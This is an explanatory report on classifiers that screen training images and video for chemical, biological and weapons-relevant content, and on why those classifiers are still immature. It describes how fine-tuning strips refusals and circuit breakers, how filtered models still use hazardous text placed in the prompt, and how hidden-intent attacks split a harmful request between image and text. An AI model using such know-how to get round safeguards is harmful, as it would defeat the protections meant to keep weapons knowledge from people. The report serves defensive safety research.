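# Maturity and cost of classifiers that screen training images and video for weapons-relevant content

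## How hazardous material is filtered out of training data

Developers first train AI models on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text, images and video. Nearly all of it is harmless, but a small part shows or describes steps that would help someone make or use a weapon. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some developers remove weapons-relevant procedures from the corpus before training so that the model never learns them.

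Filtering hazardous text out of training data costs little, and researchers have tested it publicly. No tested equivalent exists for images and video. The visual filters in use screen for nudity, violence, hate and abuse, none of which appear in a diagram of a dangerous process. Closing that gap would require a visual hazard filter, meaning any automatic system that decides whether to keep an image or video out of a corpus because of what it could teach.

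### What a pretraining corpus holds

Text is the best documented part of training data. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English web pages, contains more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers started from 8.14 trillion tokens of web text in 9.67 billion documents and trained on a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from the web and other sources. They also collected 101 million academic PDFs and converted them to plain text, which cannot contain figures.

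Models that process images need training pictures with text attached, and the most common form is the image-text pair, a picture from the web with its caption. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) reports 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B, an open dataset, and *DanQing* (2026) reports 12.8 billion in the DataComp pool. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina et al., 2026) puts private collections at 100 billion pairs or more. Most captions in the open datasets are alt-text, the short description that a web page includes for readers who cannot see the picture, and these descriptions are often vague or wrong.

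Other corpora are interleaved, meaning they keep whole pages with text and pictures in their original order. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a set for Indian languages, has about 193 million images in 50 million documents. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes web pages and entire books with their diagrams and photographs in place, some merged into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. The interleaved data in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) matters more here because it comes from PDFs in the life sciences, chemistry and materials science. Its developers measured how well a language model predicts a page's text with and without the page's images, tables and equations, to see how much these elements add. They wanted the model to learn how a figure and the paragraphs around it explain each other, and it would learn from a weapons-relevant figure in the same way.

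Video is the least explored part of training-data filtering. Hochlehnert and colleagues found 1.3 billion video addresses in web crawls and downloaded 80 million videos averaging ten minutes each. These total 13.5 million hours, or about 49 billion frames at one frame per second. The team added no safety filter during collection, reasoning that YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate uploads. But those platforms moderate based on what people may watch, and some videos they allow may still be unsuitable for training a model.

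### Why remove material before training

Besides filtering training data, developers can train a model to refuse to help weapon-makers, and they can run classifiers over users' questions and the model's answers. Once a developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can run the model without these classifiers, and a little further training (fine-tuning) removes the refusals too.

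EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is based on the idea that a model that never learned a dangerous subject can reveal little about it, even if an attacker disables its refusals. Refusals were of little use to EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, because fine-tuning can erase them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some kinds of training data also contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities, so removing a small share is worthwhile. The report lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to the dataset's quality as drawbacks.

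Some developers of gene and protein models have already filtered their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out certain viral genomes and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters that keep weapons-relevant content out of training data as a research priority.

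Filtering is less developed in practice than these endorsements suggest. Most frontier laboratories do some basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But in 2025 EleutherAI found that no developer that mentioned such filtering had published its method, how much data it removed or how the filtering affected the model. The later *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers filters for not-safe-for-work (NSFW) content and personal data, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future.

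### How to measure a filter

Suppose a developer wants to remove pictures of bicycles from a set of 1,000 street photographs, 20 of which show a bicycle. The **prevalence** of bicycles is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The filter gives each picture a **score** between 0 and 1, higher when a bicycle seems more likely, and flags pictures that score above a **threshold** the developer chooses. At a threshold of 0.5, it might flag 48 pictures, 16 with a bicycle and 32 without.

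**Recall** is the share of bicycle pictures that the filter flags, here 16 of 20. **Precision** is the share of flagged pictures that really show a bicycle, 16 of 48. The **false positive rate** is the share of bicycle-free pictures that the filter flags anyway, 32 of 980. If the developer finds four missed bicycles too many, a lower threshold will catch more of them and sweep up more innocent pictures as well:

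| Threshold | Bicycles flagged (of 20) | Other pictures flagged (of 980) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 80% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 98 | 95% | 16% | 10% |

Precision also depends on prevalence. If two of the 1,000 photographs showed bicycles instead of 20, the filter's precision at a threshold of 0.5 would be about 5%, assuming the same recall and false positive rate. Weapons-relevant procedures are presumably much rarer than two in 1,000 in a web corpus.

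### The text pipeline of *Deep Ignorance*

To find examples of what to remove, a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that a biological weapons effort would depend on. The test's developers had also released 24,453 scientific papers, selected by experts, that contain such knowledge, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The expert-selected papers are a proxy, close to the dangerous subject but not dangerous themselves, so the team could be fairly open about its methods.

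The first stage is a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, read 15,231 of the expert-selected papers, extracted scientific terms that are rare in ordinary text, and then checked each term for relevance in a second pass. The team dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, leaving 6,178. A program searches every document for these terms and adds any document with fewer than two of them to the corpus without further review. This stage cleared 91.58% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents.

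Documents with two or more blocklist terms go to the second stage, a classifier. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Training only on journal articles would have taught it to recognise their format rather than hazardous content, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. The team also added web documents that the blocklist had escalated and Llama had labelled. ModernBERT splits long documents into chunks, and the whole document is filtered out if any chunk scores above the threshold.

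The team set that threshold very low, at 0.0105. In the final stretch of training, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the two stages removed about 5% of documents at this setting and about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set, so about half of the documents it flagged were false positives. The classifier is meant to restore these documents, but it restores only some of them and also lets through some that should be removed. Both stages flagged a news item on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopaedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Removing whole documents also discards useful text, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* examines filtering individual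 tokens instead.

### What the filter did to the models

The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the data. The "strong" filter removed everything the blocklist flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the main training run but used both stages on the final 50 billion tokens. One version of the test checks which of four answers the model rates most probable, without presenting them together. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the strongly filtered one 24.4% and the weakly filtered one 26.8%, where guessing yields 25%. On multiple-choice questions that the team had cleaned of giveaways, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, the strongly filtered one 35.4% and the weakly filtered one 34.0%, so both filtered models were still clearly above chance. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, hardly changed, at 44.9% for the unfiltered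 model, 43.2% for the strongly filtered one and 44.8% for the weakly filtered one.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking broke down after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. It also broke down after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which left the filtered models unchanged.

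It is debatable how reassuring resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two accelerator chips and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more. The team hopes good data will be scarce, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. EleutherAI claims resistance against attackers with little data and does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good material.

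A second weakness, which requires no fine-tuning, is that filtered models can still use hazardous information that a user or a search tool supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the proxy papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly matched the unfiltered model when they had it.

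Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later reported broadly similar results from its own text filter. The protein-model study cites experiments by Rathi and Radford, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, which suggest that filtering hurts the targeted ability more as models grow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the corpus and also repeatedly adjusted the model's parameters during pretraining to make it worse at predicting unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless target. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many medical fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

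Filtering out toxic language has improved model safety much less than filtering out precise technical knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be because a model can pick up a tone or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere in its training data, whereas technical facts come from few documents. If so, weapons-relevant images are a good target for filtering, provided that a filter can find them. The paper did not test this because its models process only text.

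### What text has and pictures lack

The entire text pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used for training, mostly because a string search can filter text. The search runs on ordinary processors, and it left the classifier only one document in ten to check. An image can't be searched this way because its file stores a grid of colour values. Searching alt-text captions is the obvious substitute, but it will miss a hazardous diagram captioned "Figure 3". Words printed inside an image can be searched only after a program has recognised them.

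The expert-selected papers mattered almost as much, since both the blocklist and the classifier were derived from them. No comparable public set of weapons-relevant images, or of harmless proxies for them, has appeared. In biology, experts could select papers by topic from a large archive. For diagrams and laboratory footage, someone would first have to collect the items and then find specialists to judge them.

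Small classifiers, by contrast, are available for images. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, used two public detectors and one of its own to screen its collection, and removed the 1.19 million images that at least one of them flagged, leaving 118.6 million. Small image classifiers can therefore screen a corpus of this size, even without a blocklist to reduce the number of images first. However, all three detectors were trained to recognise NSFW content.

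## What existing image filters detect and what they leave out

The image filters that dataset builders use today mostly detect nudity, because they grew out of efforts to keep offensive pictures away from viewers. Newer models can check a picture against a written policy, and some of those policies mention weapons. The policy's wording matters because a filter for pictures of guns would remove very different material from a filter for instructions on making them.

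### Nudity detectors and NSFW scores

NudeNet, an open-source object detector from 2019, draws a box around each exposed body part it recognises and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of image generators that work in only a few steps, counted a generated picture as unsafe if NudeNet found at least one of five kinds of explicit nudity at the default threshold of 0.2. By that test, a picture with no body in it, such as a circuit diagram or a page from a weapons manual, would count as safe.

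The score attached to the LAION datasets rates each picture as a whole. A classifier computes it from the picture's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the result is a single value for how likely the picture is to be NSFW. The same study used this score to clean its training data, a filtered part of LAION-5B called LAION-Pop, and kept only images that scored below 0.2, which was more than 90% of them. The team had to choose the cut-off itself because, according to the study, developers of image generators usually do not disclose such details.

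*MONET* combined several of these tools. It first dropped 1.29 million images that a safety revision of LAION had flagged, then ran its three detectors. Together the two steps removed 2.1% of the pool. To audit the remaining images, it inspected the 100 whose embeddings were closest to a small set of NSFW pictures and found nothing harmful. This audit can only find images that resemble the starting pictures, so it doesn't test for hazardous diagrams. It would be easy to repeat with other starting pictures if someone had suitable ones.

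In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tested two public NSFW classifiers on a set of images covering nine categories of harm, including hate, self-harm, animal cruelty and weapons. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 50.4% and 51.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe images a filter flags and the share of safe images it lets through, so a program that calls everything safe scores 50%. The two classifiers scored close to that because they flagged some nude and pornographic images and called the rest safe. They worked as nudity filters, but a developer who ran one over a corpus and reported "safety filtering" would have removed almost nothing from the other categories.

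Researchers who study image generators often use "NSFW" more broadly. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) follows earlier work in using seven categories: illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking images. The illegal activity category could include weapons-making, but it could also include unrelated crimes such as shoplifting. The dataset's pictures also come from image generators, and a generated picture of a crime may contain no usable information about how to commit it.

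Some evidence suggests that filtering training images by how they look changes what a model can produce. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) scored 40,904 images from a generator whose developers had removed sexually explicit content from its training set. The scores for explicit content were low, which the study describes as consistent with the removal having worked. This inference assumes that large training datasets usually contain a greater share of explicit material. The study also scored violence and looked for hateful content, but it did not analyze technical knowledge.

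### Guard models and their category lists

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. Image guard models are VLMs that developers have fine-tuned to judge whether a picture breaks a written policy. They can cover more subjects than a nudity detector, and at least one team has run a pipeline with a weapons category over a web-scale collection.

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered harmful images to train their own guard model. They used a small image classifier, fine-tuned on unsafe images they had collected by hand, to pick likely candidates from LAION-400M. Four VLMs then read the definition of a category and answered whether each candidate belonged to it, and the team kept an image only if all four said yes. One of the ten categories is "Weapons_Substance_Abuse".

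Requiring four models to agree keeps precision high, which suits a team that wants clean training examples. A developer who wants to remove hazardous pictures from a corpus needs a rule closer to the one in *MONET*, which removed an image after a single positive vote. The same screening models could be used for either purpose, but recall would be very different. Xu and colleagues also built a smaller, harder test set by hand. Its 15 categories include alcohol and identity cards but not weapons.

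The policies of five very different systems show how much the coverage of weapons varies. LlavaGuard is a pair of models that Helff and colleagues built partly for auditing datasets. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's image moderation model. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* documents a classifier that checks conversations containing text and images. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint, an online service that returns a score for each of 13 categories. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, covers conversations with text and images.

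| System | Nearest category | Weapons as objects | Weapons-making | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, from Helff and colleagues | Weapons or Substance Abuse | Yes, if illegal and meant to promote violence | Not named | Not named |
| *ShieldGemma 2* | Dangerous Content | Not named | Yes, firearms and explosives | Not named |
| Llama Guard 4, from Meta | Indiscriminate Weapons; Non-Violent Crimes | Not named | Yes, including unlicensed firearms | Yes |
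| Moderation endpoint, from OpenAI | Illicit; Illicit/violent | Not named | Text only, as advice on illicit acts | Not named |
| *SingGuard* | Weapon manufacturing and illegal acquisition; Weapons of mass destruction | Illegal trade and criminal use | Yes | Yes |

LlavaGuard's weapons policy prohibits pictures of illegal weapons "with the intent to promote violence or harm" and allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. Its policy on illegal substances also covers production, allowing general educational material about manufacturing but prohibiting detailed instructions that would help someone do it. There is no matching rule for making weapons.

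Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard over ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs long used to train image classifiers. The model placed about 36,000 pictures in the weapons and substances category, which was large because ImageNet has classes for rifles, assault rifles and tanks, and flagged 11,000 of them as violating the policy. This is an informative audit of violent or illegal imagery, and it improves on an older classifier that could not tell harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. But a model trained without those 11,000 photographs would probably learn less about what guns look like in violent scenes and nearly as much about how to build them.

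The dangerous content policy for Google's ShieldGemma 2 is closer to the problem, because it prohibits images that facilitate harmful activities, such as building firearms and explosive devices. But what a classifier learns depends as much on its training images as on its policy. Google generated about 10,000 images for each policy from a tree of topics, places and styles. Google's published example for the arms topic is a painting of a gunman firing into a crowded market, which shows violence but gives no instructions.

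Another 120,000 training images came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion web images with captions. Google ran a text safety classifier over the captions of a random sample and kept images whose captions had more than a 10% probability of breaking one of the policies. A hazardous diagram with a bland caption would therefore have been unlikely to enter the training set. Searching alt-text misses such images for the same reason, and a model trained this way may have the same weakness.

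ShieldGemma 2 detected 91.9% of the dangerous images in Google's own test set of roughly 500 synthetic pictures. It detected every dangerous image in an outside test, but Google had taken the candidates for that test from another dataset's self-harm category and relabelled them under its own policy. Neither result shows much about how well the model detects diagrams or photographs that teach weapons-making. Google also lists images as out of scope if their harm comes from the combination of a picture and the words printed on it, a category that would include many labelled technical diagrams.

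Meta's Llama Guard 4 has a category for indiscriminate weapons, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. The model's categories follow a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. Producing unlicensed firearms falls under a separate category, non-violent crimes.

Meta defines each Llama Guard 4 category by what a response contains or does. The weapons category, for example, covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the creation of such weapons. Meta built the model to check what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. A picture in a pretraining corpus has no question or answer attached. A developer could still submit each picture as if a user had sent it, but Meta's published figures are for judging a model's output, so they don't measure how well this would work. For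 conversations with a single image, recall was 41% and the false positive rate was 9%. Both are averages that weight 13 categories equally, and Meta gives no separate figure for weapons. The training mix also contained about three text-only examples for every one with images, so the model may have learned the weapons category largely from text.

Six of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint accept images, and all six concern violence, self-harm or sexual content. OpenAI's documentation gives a still from a war film as an example that scores above 0.8 for violence. The two categories that would cover instructions for making a weapon, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", accept only text, and the endpoint returns 0 for both when it receives an image alone. A pipeline that treated this zero as evidence that an image is harmless would let weapons diagrams through.

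OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that it was working to extend image support to more categories. The illicit categories, which were new at the time, are still text-only in the current documentation.

**SingGuard**, from Ant Group, covers weapons the most explicitly of the five models. One category covers making or modifying weapons, trading them illegally and acquiring dangerous chemicals. Another covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including the spread of information about them. The model also takes its policy as an input, so a developer could write a rule describing weapons-relevant procedures and run the model with only that rule.

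The training data consisted of about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples with images. For categories with too few examples, the team used keywords from the policy to find or generate more images. Several general-purpose models then labelled the data, and the team kept only the items whose labels were consistent across models. On an internal human-annotated set, the labels were more than 90% accurate at separating safe items from unsafe ones.

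That result is good for moderation in general but less reassuring for CBRN content, where the hard part is telling a dangerous technical figure from an ordinary one. SingGuard's labels depend on what the labelling models know about weapons, whereas *Deep Ignorance* could rely on papers that experts had selected. Pictures that match a keyword may also show the subject without teaching anything about it. SingGuard's image test set has 10,697 unsafe pictures and 29,966 that are sensitive but benign, such as medical or educational images, so a model that blocks everything would do badly.

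### Finding a weapon and finding instructions for making one

Detecting a finished weapon is a standard object-detection task. Developers train a model to locate guns or knives in new photographs, using photographs in which annotators have drawn boxes around these weapons. The annotators need no special knowledge. Public training data includes ImageNet's weapon classes and OD-WeaponDetection, a dataset made for this purpose and cited in *SingGuard*.

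Detecting an object in an image doesn't establish whether the image would teach a model to build that object. Suppose a developer accepts pictures of bicycles but wants to remove anything that would teach a model to build one. A bicycle detector would flag a shop window with forty bicycles in it, which teaches almost nothing about building them. It would pass a drawing of a hub with arrows showing the order in which to thread the spokes, because the drawing contains no bicycle. Lowering the threshold would not help, since the detector would only flag more images as containing bicycles.

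Instructional content is also harder to label. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but judging whether a drawing would help someone build a wheel takes a person who knows how wheels are built and can tell a correct drawing from a wrong or incomplete one. For CBRN content, that person would be a specialist, often one with reason to be careful about what they share. The objects are also less distinctive than rifles, because much of the equipment relevant to chemical or biological weapons also appears in teaching laboratories, hospitals and breweries.

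Screening files for 3D-printed gun parts falls somewhere between detecting objects and detecting instructions. Such a file is a means of making a weapon, but it also defines a precise shape that a program can compare with the shapes of known parts. This approach depends on the part having a recognisable form, so it is a poor model for screening process diagrams, where the same few arrows and vessels can describe something dangerous or harmless. Small changes to a part's geometry could also defeat a simple comparison.

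### What developers disclose about visual filtering

Open dataset projects describe their filters in the most detail, and the visual filters they describe are for NSFW material. Developers of commercial models disclose less. EleutherAI's complaint about unpublished filtering methods concerned text. There is less to disclose about image filters, and a remark about image generators in *Haste Makes Waste?* suggests that even cut-offs for nudity often go unpublished. Video filtering is further behind, since Hochlehnert and colleagues had no safety filter of their own to describe.

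Llama Guard 4 and SingGuard both list CBRN content among the harms they detect in images. But Meta and Ant Group built them to moderate conversations, and the models' headline results are averages over many kinds of harm. LlavaGuard's developers had dataset auditing in mind, but it has no rule against making weapons. A developer could start from any of these models to screen a corpus today, but would have to measure how well it recognises weapons-relevant procedures before relying on it.

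Some laboratories may already have built visual hazard filters privately. They might be reluctant to describe a good one, because a detailed account of what it catches would also help people look for what it misses. A developer could avoid this problem by building and publishing a filter based on harmless stand-ins for hazardous diagrams, much as *Deep Ignorance* did with its proxy papers.

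## Why a single picture rarely shows the hazard

A filter can recognize nudity or a rifle from one frame because everything it needs is in the pixels. When Ant Group tested its largest *SingGuard* model on images without accompanying text, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92 on pornography and 0.97 on weapons. It scored lower, 0.86, on hateful memes, which can be understood only by reading the printed words and knowing whom they target.

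Procedures depend on context even more than memes do. A flask on a hotplate looks the same in a school chemistry lesson and in a weapons procedure, so a filter given only that image has to flag both or neither. The hazard depends on what goes into the flask, in what amounts and in what order, which a viewer learns from labels, narration, earlier frames or the surrounding page.

### The unit of judgement

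Before building a filter, a developer has to choose a unit of judgement, meaning how much material receives a single label. A "hazardous" label means something different for each unit:

| Unit | What the reviewer sees | What a "hazardous" label means |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The pixels alone | The picture would teach part of a procedure with nothing beside it |
| Image with caption | The picture and its short text | The two together would teach it, even if neither would alone |
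| Page | All the text and pictures, in order | The page would teach it, though many of its pictures may be harmless |
| Clip | A short stretch of video with its sound | The clip shows or explains at least one useful step |
| Whole video | Every step, with narration | The steps together would teach the procedure |

A label for a whole often doesn't fit its parts. A page on weapons production may include a portrait of a chemist, which is harmless even if the page is hazardous. An image classifier trained on labels inherited from pages would learn to flag portraits. Applying a part's label to the whole is safer, since one hazardous diagram is enough to make a page hazardous. *Deep Ignorance* relied on this when it removed a whole document because of a single chunk.

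The best unit for a filter to classify is probably the one the model trains on. In a corpus of image-text pairs, the training data leaves out the page a picture came from, so the filter should judge what a model could learn from the pair. In an interleaved corpus, the training data includes the paragraphs around each figure, so the filter should process them too. This rule is imperfect because a model can also combine facts from separate training samples.

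*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a video as having distributed harm if each of its components is harmless alone but some combination of two or more is harmful. The components can be successive segments of the video, or its picture and sound.

The team checked the idea with 20 participants and 144 videos. People who watched the whole video called 96% of the harmful videos whose meaning was spread over time harmful, while people who saw only the separate parts in shuffled order called 2.5% harmful. Most of these videos imply something offensive or dangerous by placing innocent scenes side by side, whereas a laboratory procedure is spread out because it has many steps. The definition covers both, but detection rates for one may not apply to the other.

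### Combining the scores of separate frames

Processing a long video as a whole takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to score each frame separately and combine the scores. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 screens for videos that teach people to build a bicycle wheel. It scores six frames of such a video at 0.20, 0.30, 0.10, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. Each frame shows hands, spokes or a rim, and none passes the threshold.

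The developer could take the **maximum** of the six scores or their **mean**. A third option is **noisy-or**, which treats each score as an independent probability and calculates the chance that at least one frame is a true hit: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The last option is to give all the frames, in order, to a model that reads the sequence and returns one score. The table compares these options on three videos, using invented scores:

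| Video | Maximum | Mean | Noisy-or | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a wheel (six frames) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Taking the wheel apart (the same frames in reverse) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Tour of a bicycle shop (60 frames at 0.05 each) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The maximum and the mean both miss the wheel-building video. Noisy-or catches it, but it gives the shop tour an even higher score because many small scores add up. The videos that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected average ten minutes, or 600 frames at one frame per second. At that length, noisy-or exceeds 0.5 even if every frame scores 0.0012. It also wrongly treats neighbouring frames, which are nearly identical, as independent evidence.

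The three formulas give the same result whatever the order of the frames, so they cannot distinguish building a wheel from dismantling it. Only the sequence model can, provided it uses the order.

Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, compared ways of combining frames for video search and question answering. Giving the model all the frames together worked better on both tasks than scoring each frame separately and combining the scores by maximum, mean or LogSumExp (a smoothed maximum). With separate scoring, adding frames sometimes made results worse, partly because one confident mistake on a single frame could decide the video's result. The model had no information about frame order, so it gained from seeing the frames together rather than from following the steps.

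### When one frame is enough

Lei and colleagues also found that many video tasks need very few frames. They trained a model on one randomly chosen frame per video and tested it on several frames without their order. On DiDeMo, a set of Flickr videos with written descriptions, it ranked the right video first for 53.9% of descriptions, compared with 42.8% for an earlier model trained on 64 frames per video. The popular datasets mostly tested recognition of objects and scenes, which a single frame often shows.

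The team then built a harder test from short clips of people handling objects, with search phrases such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it". The one-frame model ranked the right action first in 42.0% of searches, while a version that read four frames in order did so in 77.0%.

Later benchmarks often had the same weakness. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open video model, kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks after the researchers shuffled the frames. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), shuffling raised some scores. Benchmark builders have responded by removing questions that models can answer from a still image. On *TimeBlind* (2026), which tests understanding of events over time, GPT-5 scored 52.2% with one random frame and 49.6% with shuffled frames, both close to chance.

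How many frames a filter needs depends on how finely it has to distinguish. A few are probably enough to tell that a video is about building wheels, and a developer willing to remove everything on a narrow topic may need no more than that. Telling a hazardous procedure from ordinary laboratory work with the same equipment is more like telling building from dismantling, which depends on the order of the frames. *What Happens When* suggests that models do well on shuffled frames because they infer a plausible story from common sense. A hazard filter that did the same could mistake a hazardous procedure for a chemistry lesson, since that is the most plausible explanation for a flask on a hotplate.

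### What models make of laboratory and instructional video

Models that can follow a sequence may still fail to follow a skilled procedure. *ExAct*, a 2025 benchmark, has 3,521 questions on skilled physical activities, including cooking and bicycle repair, each with five possible answers. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.35% correctly, compared with 82.02% for human experts. Newer models would probably do better.

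Laboratory video is closer to what a weapons filter would have to judge. *ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on videos of real experiments. It has about 7,800 questions drawn from JoVE, a source of peer-reviewed experiment videos, according to the survey *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026). The first level asks about tools, materials and actions, and the second asks whether the steps are complete and in the right order. According to OpenGVLab's project page for *ExpVid*, models struggle with both fine visual detail and the logic of long procedures.

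*LabOPBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from 756 expert-written questions on organic synthesis and materials science. The eight models it tested often misread experimental evidence or made judgements that did not fit the laboratory context.

*VCRBench* (2025) cuts instructional YouTube videos into clips of single steps, such as seasoning a steak and then grilling it, shuffles the clips and asks models to put them back in order. A similar test on harmless laboratory videos would show whether a candidate filter uses order. *SiMing-Bench* (2026), which covers clinical skills, asks models whether each step was correct given what came before. It argues that earlier benchmarks mostly test whether a model recognises events.

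A filter needs to recognise the steps of a procedure, but it does not need to grade the procedure this carefully, because a developer can remove flawed or incomplete ones too. Ideally, it would also interpret video about as well as the model it protects, or that model may learn from details the filter misses. This is hard to achieve because filters have to be cheap to run.

### When the image and the text are each harmless

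A picture and its text can each be harmless but unsafe in combination. SingGuard-Bench, the test set that Ant Group released with *SingGuard*, includes such "hidden-intent" cases. Each starts from a harmful intent and splits the evidence for it between the image and the text. Connecting the two can take several steps of reasoning or specialist knowledge.

*Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (2025) describes a similar dataset. GPT-4o wrote innocent-looking questions about ordinary photographs, and another model then answered each question without the picture. The dataset excludes any question that proved unsafe by itself.

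Ant Group reports results for a group of attacks that combine image and text:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 27% | 94% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 37% | 80% |
| SingGuard-4B | 67% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68% | 91% |
| SingGuard-8B | 92% | 89% |
| SingGuard-2B | 92% | 91% |
| LLaVAShield | 98% | 59% |

The general model missed almost three-quarters of the unsafe cases. LLaVAShield caught nearly all of them, but the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 38% of the harmless ones, compared with about 5% for SingGuard-2B. Even a 5% rate would wrongly flag about 50 million of every billion harmless pictures.

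These scores are an imperfect measure of hidden intent because the benchmark also includes other attacks, such as text printed inside the image, and Ant Group gives no separate figure for the hidden-intent cases. SingGuard also had an advantage because its training data included attacks that Ant Group built by the same splitting method.

A test can also appear to need both image and text when one is enough. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, examined five public benchmarks of this kind, though not SingGuard-Bench. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, simple colour statistics of the images reached 1.0, so a classifier could separate safe from unsafe items perfectly without reading the request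 or understanding the picture. They also built a set in which each photograph appears once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. On that set, a classifier given a blank grey image instead of the photograph still reached 0.96 from the wording alone.

Zhang and colleagues then designed a test without these shortcuts. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled, while asking for a description is harmless in both cases. Each group combines two photographs with two questions, and only one of the four combinations is unsafe. A classifier that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe combination first in at most half of the groups. Small classifiers reading the internal activations of two vision-language models ranked it first in 96% and 93% of groups, so the information is present inside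 these models. But when Zhang and colleagues moved similar classifiers from one benchmark to another, their AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, so they are not yet a dependable filter.

Blanking out the image and then the text is a quick way to test a visual hazard filter. If the score barely changes, the filter isn't combining the two.

Video models did worse on distributed harm. Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, and none identified more than 45% of the harmful videos. Given only a generic instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 18% of the videos whose harm was spread over time. Adding definitions of the harmful categories raised this to 44%. These figures understate plain recall, because a video counted only if the model both flagged it and explained the harm correctly. Going from 8 frames to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7%, which suggests that the models received the relevant scenes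 but failed to connect them. Reading small labels and measurements would probably require more frames and higher resolution.

Training helped much more than extra frames. Wang and colleagues trained open models on their own examples, which raised detection by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest models without worsening results on harmless videos. *Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from a detector that first lists the visible and audible evidence and then infers what it implies. A detector for weapons-relevant procedures would need its own training examples, which are much harder to obtain.

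### Hazards that one picture can carry

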